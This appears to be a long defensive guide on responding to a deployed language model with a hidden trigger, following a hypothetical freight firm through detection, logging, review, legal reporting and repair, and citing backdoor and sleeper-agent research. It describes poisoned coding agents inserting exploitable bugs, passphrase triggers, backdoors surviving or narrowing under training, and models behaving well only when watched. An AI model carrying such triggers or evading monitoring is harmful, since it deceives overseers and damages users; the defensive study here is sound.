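Halden had considered months of bookings, emails and code sound partly because nobody had complained. After the discovery, it knows that the assistant could produce bad work without anyone complaining, so it needs to reassess all of that work, starting with whatever the trigger could have affected.

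### When the suspicion is wrong

Refusing a sound model also does harm. If Halden turned down every model with a 4.9% chance of a hidden failure, it would reject 951 sound models for every 49 bad ones. People would then have to do the work. At three minutes per request, 50,000 requests a day would take 2,500 hours, which would require more than 300 clerks. If the clerks got one request in 200 wrong, Halden would have 250 bad results a day instead of 50, although no outsider could choose which requests went wrong.

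Keeping the model but distrusting everything it does can be worse than either trusting it or doing without it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

A government may reasonably refuse a model without proof that anything is wrong with it. In February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products. The department called the security risk unacceptable, citing the data the products collect and a foreign government's power to demand it. The order did not depend on anyone finding a hidden trigger, and CrowdStrike published its Tibet results only later that year.

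The decision is easy to defend because the agencies could use other products, so they lost little by refusing this one, even if nothing was wrong with it. But it's a poor guide for a company that wants to run DeepSeek's published weights on its own server. That company could keep its data from DeepSeek, but any trigger in the weights would still be in the files it downloads.

A false claim that a model has a backdoor can do damage even if the model has no flaw. A rival supplier might make such a claim to win a contract, or an attacker might make it to get Halden to return to an older version with a weakness the attacker knows. Halden's supplier can't disprove the claim with a clean record, however long.

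Suppose people make such claims ten times as often about backdoored models as about sound ones. The earlier checks left about a 0.3% chance that somebody had planted a backdoor in Halden's model, and an unsupported claim would raise that chance to about 3%. That justifies some questions and perhaps temporarily tighter limits on payments, but hardly justifies switching the assistant off.

Demonstrating a true claim is much easier than refuting a false one, so Halden should ask the accuser for the trigger and the behaviour it causes. An accuser who doesn't want to publish the trigger can give it to an independent tester, who checks it the same way as a string from a scanner. If the accuser can name neither a trigger nor a behaviour, Halden has nothing to test and should give the claim very little weight.

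## Responding when the model switches

Suppose a new Halden customer sends its orders in a file format that no other customer uses. The format triggers a switch in the assistant's behaviour, and it lists too few pallets on the carrier's order whenever it reads one of these files. This happens 50 times a day. Two weeks after the customer joined, a clerk asks why a carrier has charged extra for a load.

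Halden now has to establish that something is wrong, contain the harm, preserve the evidence, find the cause, check the assistant's earlier work and notify the people affected. It would do the same for an ordinary software fault, but a hidden trigger makes every step harder.

### Noticing

An ordinary fault usually affects everyone who uses the same function, and it often leaves an error message. A triggered failure affects few requests and its output looks normal, so the reports that reach Halden look like isolated oddities. If one wrong order in 50 leads to a complaint, Halden gets one extra complaint a day. If it already gets about 100 a day on all subjects, that number varies by about 10, so nobody will notice one more.

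The pattern is much easier to see if Halden sorts complaints by customer. Suppose a typical customer complains once a week, while the new one complains eight times. In a given week, only about one typical customer in 100,000 would complain eight or more times by chance. With 1,000 customers, an alarm set at eight complaints would go off by mistake about once every two years. Halden should also sort complaints by route, carrier, date and model version, because it can't know in advance which of these the trigger depends on, though each extra way of sorting adds some false alarms.

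Two incidents from 2026 show how long detection can take, although nobody has shown that a hidden trigger caused either of them. OpenAI traced July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July and OpenAI's account dates it to 11 July, so tracing it took nine to eleven days. On 10 September, the Australian government received a report of access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, that had happened 84 days earlier, on 18 June. Some of that delay may have come between the discovery and the report. At Halden, 50 bad requests a day would add up to 550 in 11 days and 4,200 in 84.

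### Containing the harm

Halden can't switch off a faulty pallet count and leave everything else running, as it could with ordinary software, because a language model has no separate part that counts pallets. Halden uses the same weights to answer customers, write code and send email, so stopping the model stops every service built on it. Doing all that work by hand would take more than 300 clerks, so Halden should decide beforehand which services can stop, for how long, and who may give the order.

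Halden can usually withdraw the assistant's permissions one at a time, because other software carries out its actions. In the first hour, Halden could hold all 2,000 of the day's irreversible actions for human approval, which would take more than four people. It could also give the new customer's 50 orders to a clerk, which would take about two and a half hours a day. The second measure takes far less staff time, but it only works if Halden is right that the failure occurs only with this customer's orders. Until someone has confirmed that, Halden should do both.

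Engineers often respond to a fault by rolling the service back to an earlier version, which works if the latest change introduced the fault. Here the trouble began when a customer arrived, with no change to the model, so there is no obvious version to return to. An earlier version may also have learned the same behaviour, from the same base model or from most of the same freight letters.

Before rolling back, Halden can test this by sending one of the customer's files to the earlier version with all actions blocked. The test takes minutes but requires an input that triggers the failure. Without one, Halden can only roll back and wait, and a period without complaints is weak evidence that the rollback worked. If complaints arrive at random about once a day, there is a 5% chance of getting none for three days even if nothing has changed. The customer may also have sent no orders that week,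 or an attacker may have noticed the investigation and stopped.

Removing the trigger from the model takes longer, so the temporary limits may have to stay in place for weeks. Halden should choose limits that its staff can keep up for that long.

### Preserving the evidence

A programmer can read the source code of ordinary software months after a fault. The files of a language model don't show which input led to which output, and a slightly different input may produce a perfectly good answer. If Halden didn't record the input, it may never see the failure again. It therefore has to log the following from the first day of service:

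- the full input exactly as the model received it, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation, documents, tool results and the date, since the trigger can be in any of them
- the model version, as a checksum of the files or as the fixed version number that an API provider supplies
- the settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, along with the server and software that handled the request
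- every tool call, with its contents, result and time, because the assistant's reply may not mention what it did
- the full output, with a reference number that links it to the resulting booking, email or piece of code

If an average request takes 20 kilobytes, the log grows by one gigabyte a day, which costs very little to store. The main decision is how long to keep it. If Halden deletes logs after 30 days and notices a failure after 84, it can no longer check 54 days of work, or 2.7 million outputs, of which about 2,700 would be bad.

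*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, reports that the European Commission gives a similar reason for its rules on serious incidents. Information about the run-up to an incident is often scattered, and it may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident. The Commission therefore expects providers to keep records before anything happens.

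Full logs also contain customers' names, addresses and prices, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. Halden could encrypt them, let two named investigators open them only during an incident, and record each access. On the day Halden suspects a failure, it should suspend automatic deletion and copy the model's files before the supplier replaces them. A company that uses a model through an API can't copy the files and has to ask the provider to keep that version.

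### Finding the cause

Halden has to find the cause by experiment, because the model's files contain no explicit instruction to use the wrong pallet count. An investigator starts by taking a logged request that got a bad answer and replaying it 20 times, keeping the original date and blocking all actions. If all 20 answers are good, the failure could still occur up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence), or the log may have left something out.

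If the failure comes back, the investigator can cut the input in half, see which half still produces it, then halve that again. Twelve rounds reduce 4,000 words to one. This doesn't work when the trigger needs two conditions that end up in different halves, because neither half then causes the failure. The investigator should instead remove one small piece at a time and note which removals stop the failure. At Halden, removing text makes no difference, but the pallet counts are correct once the investigator saves the same order in another format.

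The investigator also has to find out whether the cause is in the weights. Running the same files on a different type of server, with different serving software, helps to settle this. If the failure disappears, the hardware or the serving software is probably at fault. If it stays, the cause is more likely to be in the weights or in something both runs share, such as Halden's program for reading order files. Halden can rule that program out by checking in the log that the model received the right number of pallets.

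### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents such a response in unusual detail. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults worsened some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The faults were in the hardware and software that run the model, not in a trigger in its weights. The investigators still faced much of what Halden would face, including scattered complaints, normal test results and intermittent failures.

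Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are versions of Claude.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform on 18 September |
| A wrong server setting made very unlikely words probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
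| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

At first, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then, the growing complaints had led Anthropic to investigate.

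A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8% of requests, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this if each message were routed independently. But a follow-up message tended to go to the same server as the one before, so a user who tried again would often get another poor answer, while a colleague with the same question saw nothing wrong.

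Customers' experience also depended on where they bought access. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If Halden had used Claude through Google and asked a Bedrock customer about problems, that customer could have correctly reported some even though Halden had seen none.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If the routing fault had cut the model's score from 80% to 40% on the 0.8% of requests it affected, the average would have fallen by only 0.3 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question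 benchmark by about 1.3 points. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would have missed the fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

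The three faults had different effects, which helped Anthropic tell them apart. The wrong setting could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code, and it affected only Anthropic's own service. The routing fault also affected customers on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Anthropic says users helped it isolate the faults by describing specific changes and sending examples.

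The compiler bug was the hardest to find. Claude chooses each word at random from the most likely candidates. On one type of chip, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of precision and could give different results for which candidate was most likely, so the best word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one case of this in December 2024. In late August, it deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a second bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

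That condition behaved much like a trigger, except that users could neither put it in a request nor see it there. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the failure changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. They isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Nobody could have found the cause from the text of the request alone, so Halden's log should also include the server and the software.

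Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Halden should also be willing to act without proof when a measure is easy to carry out and reverse. But Halden can't count on the same success. Anthropic's rollbacks worked because the earlier software didn't contain the fault and the weights were sound. Its engineers could also read the code, yet the first fix came 28 days after the first fault began.

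### The look-back review

A look-back review checks what the model produced before anyone noticed the failure. In 14 days, Halden's assistant produced 700,000 outputs. If Halden knows the trigger, it can search the logs for that trigger and narrow the review to 700 outputs. Otherwise, all 700,000 remain suspect. The table is based on one person reading 500 outputs a day.

| What Halden checks | Outputs | Working days for one reader |
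|---|---|---|
| Requests with the known trigger | 700 | 1.4 |
| Cases where a second model disagrees | About 14,600 | 29 |
| All irreversible actions | 28,000 | 56 |
| Everything from the last 14 days | 700,000 | 1,400 |
| Everything from eight months of service | 12 million | 24,000 |

The last row matters because if the trigger is unknown, the date of the first switch is unknown too. The clerk asked the question on day 14, but an earlier customer might have used the same format for months without checking its invoices.

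The method in the second row uses computing to reduce the reading. Halden replays every logged request on a model from another developer and reads only the cases where the two models propose different actions. If the proposals differ on 2% of honest requests and 82% of triggered ones, as in the earlier example, those cases include about 14,000 false alarms and 574 bad orders, and the review misses the other 126 bad orders. This method also needs complete logs, because the second model must receive all the input the first one received.

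Knowing the symptom can help almost as much as knowing the trigger. Halden's logs contain the customer's pallet count and the one on the carrier's order, so a short program can compare them in all 700,000 cases. It would find the wrong orders and show that they all came from one customer, which might reveal the trigger. In 2026, according to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic rechecked more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems. That is about one in 47,000, too rare to find by reading a small sample.

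The pallet comparison will miss any other effects of the trigger, such as weak code, so someone should read the other outputs from the 700 triggered requests too. Halden should also read a random sample of the remaining outputs in case there is a second trigger. If 3,000 of these are all sound, and the reader would have recognised a bad one, the rest could still include up to about 700 bad outputs at 95% confidence.

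Code is the hardest output to review because it keeps running after Halden has stopped the model that wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a hypothetical case set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding agent. The agent then adds exploitable bugs only when the code looks American, for instance because of its naming style. The bugs are subtle and rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes.

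The agent's developer discovers this nine months later. Every system updated in the meantime becomes suspect, and the government and companies effectively rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. The scenario illustrates a danger without estimating how likely it is, and it combines several things going badly at once. But it does show that knowing the trigger narrows a review only if the trigger is rare. Nearly all the code under review here looks American, so searching for the trigger would exclude almost nothing.

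Banerjee and Aarne also mention a version in which the trigger is a passphrase that insiders slip into chosen files. Once somebody found the passphrase, companies could search for it and concentrate on the code that the agent wrote after reading those files. They would need to search the agent's logged inputs, because an insider could have deleted the passphrase from the files afterwards.

Rewriting everything is probably a last resort even in the first version. If Halden's assistant makes 20 code changes a day, it would make 5,400 in nine months, and one programmer would need about a year and a half to review them at half an hour each. Halden could start with code that handles payments or accepts connections from the internet, using a scanner and another developer's model. It would have to fix any bug it found, so it would not need to work out whether the model had inserted the bug because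 of the trigger or simply made a mistake. The review could still miss subtle weaknesses, so rewriting the most sensitive parts might take less work than trying to prove that the code is sound.

### Telling the people affected

Halden may have to write to customers about a switch before it knows what went wrong or has a fix in place, whereas with an ordinary fault it could often report both. It can still tell them the dates, the type of order affected and what to check on their invoices. It should separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and not promise that all other orders are correct.

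Anthropic updated its customers through notices on its status page. On 12 September, it wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes, acted on each and saw no ongoing problems. It marked the incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the routing fix reached all of Amazon's platform. A customer who buys a model through another company should therefore ask when a fix will reach that company's servers.

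Halden should tell its supplier on the first day, because the same trigger may work on the model the supplier's other customers use. Halden should send the trigger privately at first. If someone planted it, publishing it would let anyone use it against every company that runs the model. But the supplier shouldn't keep it secret for long from customers who need it to search their own logs.

### Legal duties to report

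As of December 2026, the main AI incident laws in the European Union and California place their duties on developers and providers. They don't require a company like Halden to report a failure just because it uses a language model.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The law of the European Union (2024) lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but it turns the general duty into deadlines. The text in *AI Act Documents* sets these limits for the initial report:

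| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days after the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 |

A provider must report once it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, without waiting to reproduce the failure. The initial report doesn't need a root cause analysis. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including that analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.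 As act legal notes, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These deadlines can't shorten the time it takes to notice a failure. If a provider learns of a serious security breach nine months after its model caused it, a report five days later still meets the deadline.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that only the systems' providers have a duty to report serious incidents under the article. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so a provider should get legal advice on when its reporting duty begins. Arranging ordinary road haulage probably isn't a high-risk use.

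California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A supplier that only fine-tunes a downloaded model is unlikely to use that much computing power. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Halden could report a frontier model's failure itself.

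**A dormant trigger found before it does harm** generally doesn't have to be reported as an incident under either law. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms (quoted in the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance), so a trigger that hasn't yet led to any of them doesn't qualify. This fits poorly with the purpose of Article 73, which the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes as detecting risks early.

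The code of practice partly fills the gap for providers that have signed it. They must update their safety report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. The code's examples include near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and developments that cast doubt on whether earlier tests apply to real use. A trigger that makes a coding model write exploitable software could well qualify on the second ground, but one that makes a model miscount pallets almost certainly wouldn't, because the code covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers have a "reasonable" time to complete the update and must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving it.

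California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This could include a model that behaves well only when its developer is watching. But the fourth kind excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and an auditor would most likely find a dormant trigger through such an evaluation.

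It can be unclear whether an incident must be reported, even after it has happened. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hardwareluxx reports that other experts doubt the Act covers tests before a model's release, while a Commission official thinks it can if the effects reach the EU market.

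Halden may still have duties under other laws and its own contracts. If a switch exposes personal data, EU data protection law normally requires Halden to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This deadline is shorter than most of the deadlines in the AI laws, and it applies even if Halden hasn't found the trigger. Halden's contract with its supplier should also require the supplier to report any trigger it discovers, including one that has done no harm, because neither AI law gives Halden a right to be told.

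## Repairing or replacing the model, and deciding when to use it again

Halden has contained the pallet error, but its model still miscounts pallets in one file format. It can return to an older version, move to a different model, give the work to people or ask the supplier to repair the model. A company that uses a model through an API has fewer choices, because only the provider can change the weights.

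### Further training

The most obvious repair is to fine-tune the model on more examples of good behaviour. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model's answers differ from the examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model already answers well, so training changes almost nothing and the triggered behaviour mostly remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that the "sleeper agents" of 2024 survived safety training.

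*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from a controlled test with six models and eight backdoors. Each backdoor had three rare words as its trigger and an effect such as switching to French or writing in capitals. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training on ordinary web text left the backdoors as strong as before.

If Halden knows the trigger, the supplier can include it in the training examples, followed by the correct output. The model then makes its errors during training, where they can be corrected. Bouger and colleagues did this for one backdoor at a time, putting its trigger into about 200 of 20,000 texts. They suppressed the targeted backdoor in twenty training steps and report no harm to the model's ordinary performance.

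The training also suppressed some backdoors it hadn't targeted. In the Llama model, removing the switch to German removed the switch to French as well. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed the other kinds. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the model, using prompts that contained backdoor B's trigger:

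distance = sum over components of |change from removing A − change from removing B|

When they trained against backdoor A, backdoor B kept working until this distance fell below a certain level, then stopped abruptly. Halden can't use the distance to check for an unknown trigger, because calculating it requires a model from which someone has already removed that trigger.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor. However, all their triggers had the same form, and they acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. Learning this would not help against a backdoor triggered by a file format.

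### Pruning neurons and suppressing features

Pruning disables neurons instead of retraining them. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for strings that make a model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. They then compare each neuron's average activity with and without those strings, and greatly reduce the weights of the neurons whose activity jumps or changes sign, which are about 0.1% of the total.

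Tests of the method used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often such requests succeeded, averaged over four ways of planting the backdoor.

| Model | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
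| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 2.9% |

Targeted pruning kept about 97% of the models' ordinary performance in conversation, coding and following instructions. Standard pruning, which was designed to make models smaller, significantly reduced performance, especially in the Llama and Qwen models.

Fine-tuning did better here than in the experiment by Bouger and colleagues, probably because the examples taught safe responses to harmful requests, the behaviour the trigger turned off. But it still left success rates above 50% in both Llama models. Halden would also have to check that such training didn't make its assistant refuse honest requests.

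Li and colleagues tested only backdoors that make a model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. A wrong pallet count involves no refusal, so Halden's supplier would be trying something new if it looked for neurons that react differently to the same order in two formats. An edit like Lazarus would be easier to repair, because the supplier could copy the altered neurons' original values back from the base model.

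Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change the model's internal activity whenever it runs. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of separate features. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a model and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. To suppress a feature, they altered the activity h as follows:

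h′ = h + α × d

Here d is the feature's direction and α is a negative number that sets the strength.

When a backdoor made the model misjudge the tone of a text, suppressing one of the five features reduced the backdoor's success by 96%. Suppressing the same feature reduced the success of a similar backdoor, planted by editing the weights, by only 42%, and none of the other four features did better. For a backdoor that made the model print a fixed threat, the reduction was only 8%, while suppressing a different feature stopped the behaviour completely. An engineer would therefore need to know which behaviour to stop before choosing which feature to suppress.

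Mahmoud and colleagues consider this a diagnostic tool, not yet a defence for live systems, and warn that suppressing too many features could harm normal behaviour. They had more practical success with prevention. When they blocked the shared features during fine-tuning, one backdoor worked 3% of the time instead of 95%, though in a smaller model another backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Halden's supplier could try this the next time it trains on letters it can't fully check, but that wouldn't repair the current model.

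### Retraining from clean data

The supplier can also discard its version and fine-tune the base model again on corrected data. This removes whatever the model learned from the old letters, as long as the supplier finds all the letters responsible. How much the unwanted behaviour decreases depends on how well the supplier cleans the data, so no general figure applies. Ordinary ability should roughly recover if enough good letters remain.

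Removing most of the bad examples from the training data may achieve little. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions with an instruction to format the answer like program code. The share of misaligned answers, including hostile and dangerous ones, was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture and still 22.3% when it made up 20%. Without the formatting instruction, the share was below 0.4% for all these mixtures, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

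Fresh fine-tuning also leaves in place any trigger that was already in the base model. Removing such a trigger by retraining would mean repeating pretraining on clean text, which only a large developer could realistically do.

### How TrojAI scored repairs

The TrojAI programme added repair to its goals in 2022. In its final report, Reese and colleagues combine the removal of the backdoor and the preservation of ordinary ability in one score, called fidelity:

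fidelity = [(F_before − F_after) / F_before] × [S_after / S_before]

F is the share of triggered inputs that produce the bad behaviour, and S is the model's score on ordinary tasks. A perfect repair scores 1.

In a 2024 round with image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and models that never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate. A method that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79. The report gives two scores, 0.94 and 0.97, for another method that corrects the model's internal activity. That method had learned from 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, and no one has a comparable collection of freight assistants for Halden to use.

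Selective Amnesia, another TrojAI method, doesn't require the trigger. It trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. Reese and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences on image and text tasks. The method would be harder to apply to an assistant that writes emails, because an email has no simple equivalent of a random label.

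Two repairs can get the same score but affect Halden very differently. A repair scores 0.9 if it leaves a tenth of the triggered failures without reducing ordinary ability, or if it removes every triggered failure but reduces ordinary ability by a tenth. The first would leave Halden with 5 bad orders a day. If the assistant used to handle 99% of its 50,000 daily requests correctly, the second would add 4,950 bad results a day. Even a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share handled correctly would add 50, as many as the repair removes. Halden should therefore replay its own logged requests on the old and repaired versions and read the cases where their actions differ, instead of relying on a general benchmark.

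### Why removal is so hard to prove

A repair can pass a test of the known trigger without removing the behaviour, because the model may have learned to respond to a narrower trigger. Researchers tried to repair the sleeper agents with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, in some settings this made the models better at recognising the real trigger. Prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, so a tester who tried them would have seen an apparent improvement while the backdoor remained.

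Training on good examples can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest conversations. The models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

Suppose Halden's supplier trains its model on 200 corrected files from the new customer. The model might learn to count pallets correctly whenever that customer's name appears, but still miscount them when another customer uses the same format. In that case, another thousand tests with the new customer's files would all pass.

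Halden can check for this kind of narrowing by testing which variants of the trigger work before the repair. In one backdoored Llama model, Li and colleagues found that the planted trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, "Magic" on 36% and the fragment "gic" on 32%. A tester could give the repair team half of the working variants and keep the rest secret. If the secret variants also stop working after the repair, it has probably changed more than the model's response to the examples used in the repair.

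Passing tests after a repair wouldn't prove that the behaviour is gone, since a remaining trigger might be a variant the tester never thought of. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

### When a partial repair is enough

A partial repair can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues found that the methods they tested often reduced bad behaviour even when the cues were present. They suggest these methods may help developers who know the methods' limits. If a repair worked as well on Halden's model as targeted pruning did on average, the 50 bad orders a day would fall to about two.

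That would be good enough for the pallet error, because the trigger comes up in ordinary business, each mistake costs a limited amount, and a simple program can catch the remaining two by comparing the pallet counts.

It wouldn't be enough against someone who knows the trigger and can keep trying. If a triggered request still succeeds 2.9% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It also wouldn't be enough if a single success could ruin the company. In those cases, Halden has to use another model or take away this one's ability to perform the action.

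### Comparing the options

The costs and times below are the security manager's guesses, including tests. Clerks cost £20 an hour.

| Option | Cost | Time needed | What it shares with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the customer's files before the assistant reads them | £2,000 | 1 week | Everything, since the model stays the same |
| Return to an older version | £5,000 | A few days | Base model, supplier and most of the letters |
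| Repair the weights | £20,000 | 1 month | Base model, supplier and letters |
| Fine-tune the base model again on corrected letters | £40,000 | 2 months | Base model and supplier |
| Move to another supplier and a different base model | £100,000 | 4 months | Possibly some web text |
| Give the customer's 50 orders to a clerk | £50 a day | None | Nothing |
| Give all requests to people | £50,000 a day | Months of recruitment | Nothing |

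Converting the files is by far the cheapest lasting measure. Reese and colleagues call this input purification, and it works here because Halden knows what to remove. The flaw stays in the model, though, and the bad behaviour will return if a file bypasses the converter, for example as an email attachment. A clerk can handle the orders while a programmer builds the converter.

An older version is worth using only if it passes the test with the customer's files, and it may bring back faults the supplier has since fixed. Switching to a new supplier avoids most of the shared causes, unless the new supplier trains its model on Halden's uncorrected logs. Those logs contain 700 wrong orders, and the new model could learn the same mistake from them.

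The choice between repair and replacement depends largely on how likely the repaired model is to have another hidden failure. Let x be that chance. Suppose a replacement that has passed the usual checks has a 5% chance of a hidden failure, and that such a failure would cost £350,000, the price of 700 bad actions at £500 each. Replacement costs £80,000 more than repairing the weights, so it is worth the extra money if

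(x − 0.05) × £350,000 > £80,000

which means x has to be above about 28%. For an accidental error with a clear explanation, the manager might guess 15% and choose the repair. If somebody planted the trigger, they may have planted others, and a deliberate attack could cost far more than £350,000. Halden should then replace the model, and choose one with a different base if the trigger came from pretraining.

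### Conditions for returning to service

These five conditions are the author's own synthesis, not an established standard.

1. **The cause is known.** The explanation should predict which new inputs will make the old model fail, and those predictions should turn out to be right.
2. **The trigger and its near variants no longer work.** The tests should include variants that the repair team has never seen. They should also show that the model does its ordinary work as well as before.
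3. **People who did not do the repair have audited the new version.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that when a model changes after its evaluation, the results describe an earlier snapshot. The auditors therefore have to repeat the old tests.
4. **The model starts with narrower permissions.** Halden can widen them in stages.
5. **There is a date for review.** Halden should write down beforehand which results would lead it to widen the permissions, keep them as they are or withdraw the model.

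Suppose Halden has found the trigger. The supplier discovers that nearly all its letters with files in this format came from one firm that shipped half-size pallets and counted two as one, so the model learned to halve the number. To check this explanation, Halden makes 50 new files with invented customers and predicts the wrong count that the old model will give for each. The old model gives the predicted count every time, which meets the first condition.

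The supplier corrects the letters and fine-tunes the base model again. Halden keeps ten variants secret, including files with reordered columns, files in German and files attached to emails. It runs 300 tests of each, and a program checks the counts. If every test passes, the failure rate for each variant is below 1% at 95% confidence. An outside auditor then examines the new version for other problems.

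For the first month, the assistant only drafts this customer's orders, and a program blocks any order whose pallet count differs from the file. If all 1,500 orders that month are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.2%, or one bad order every ten days. At the review, Halden can let the assistant send the orders itself and keep the program running, since it costs almost nothing. If the program has blocked even one order, the assistant goes back to drafting until someone has explained the wrong count.

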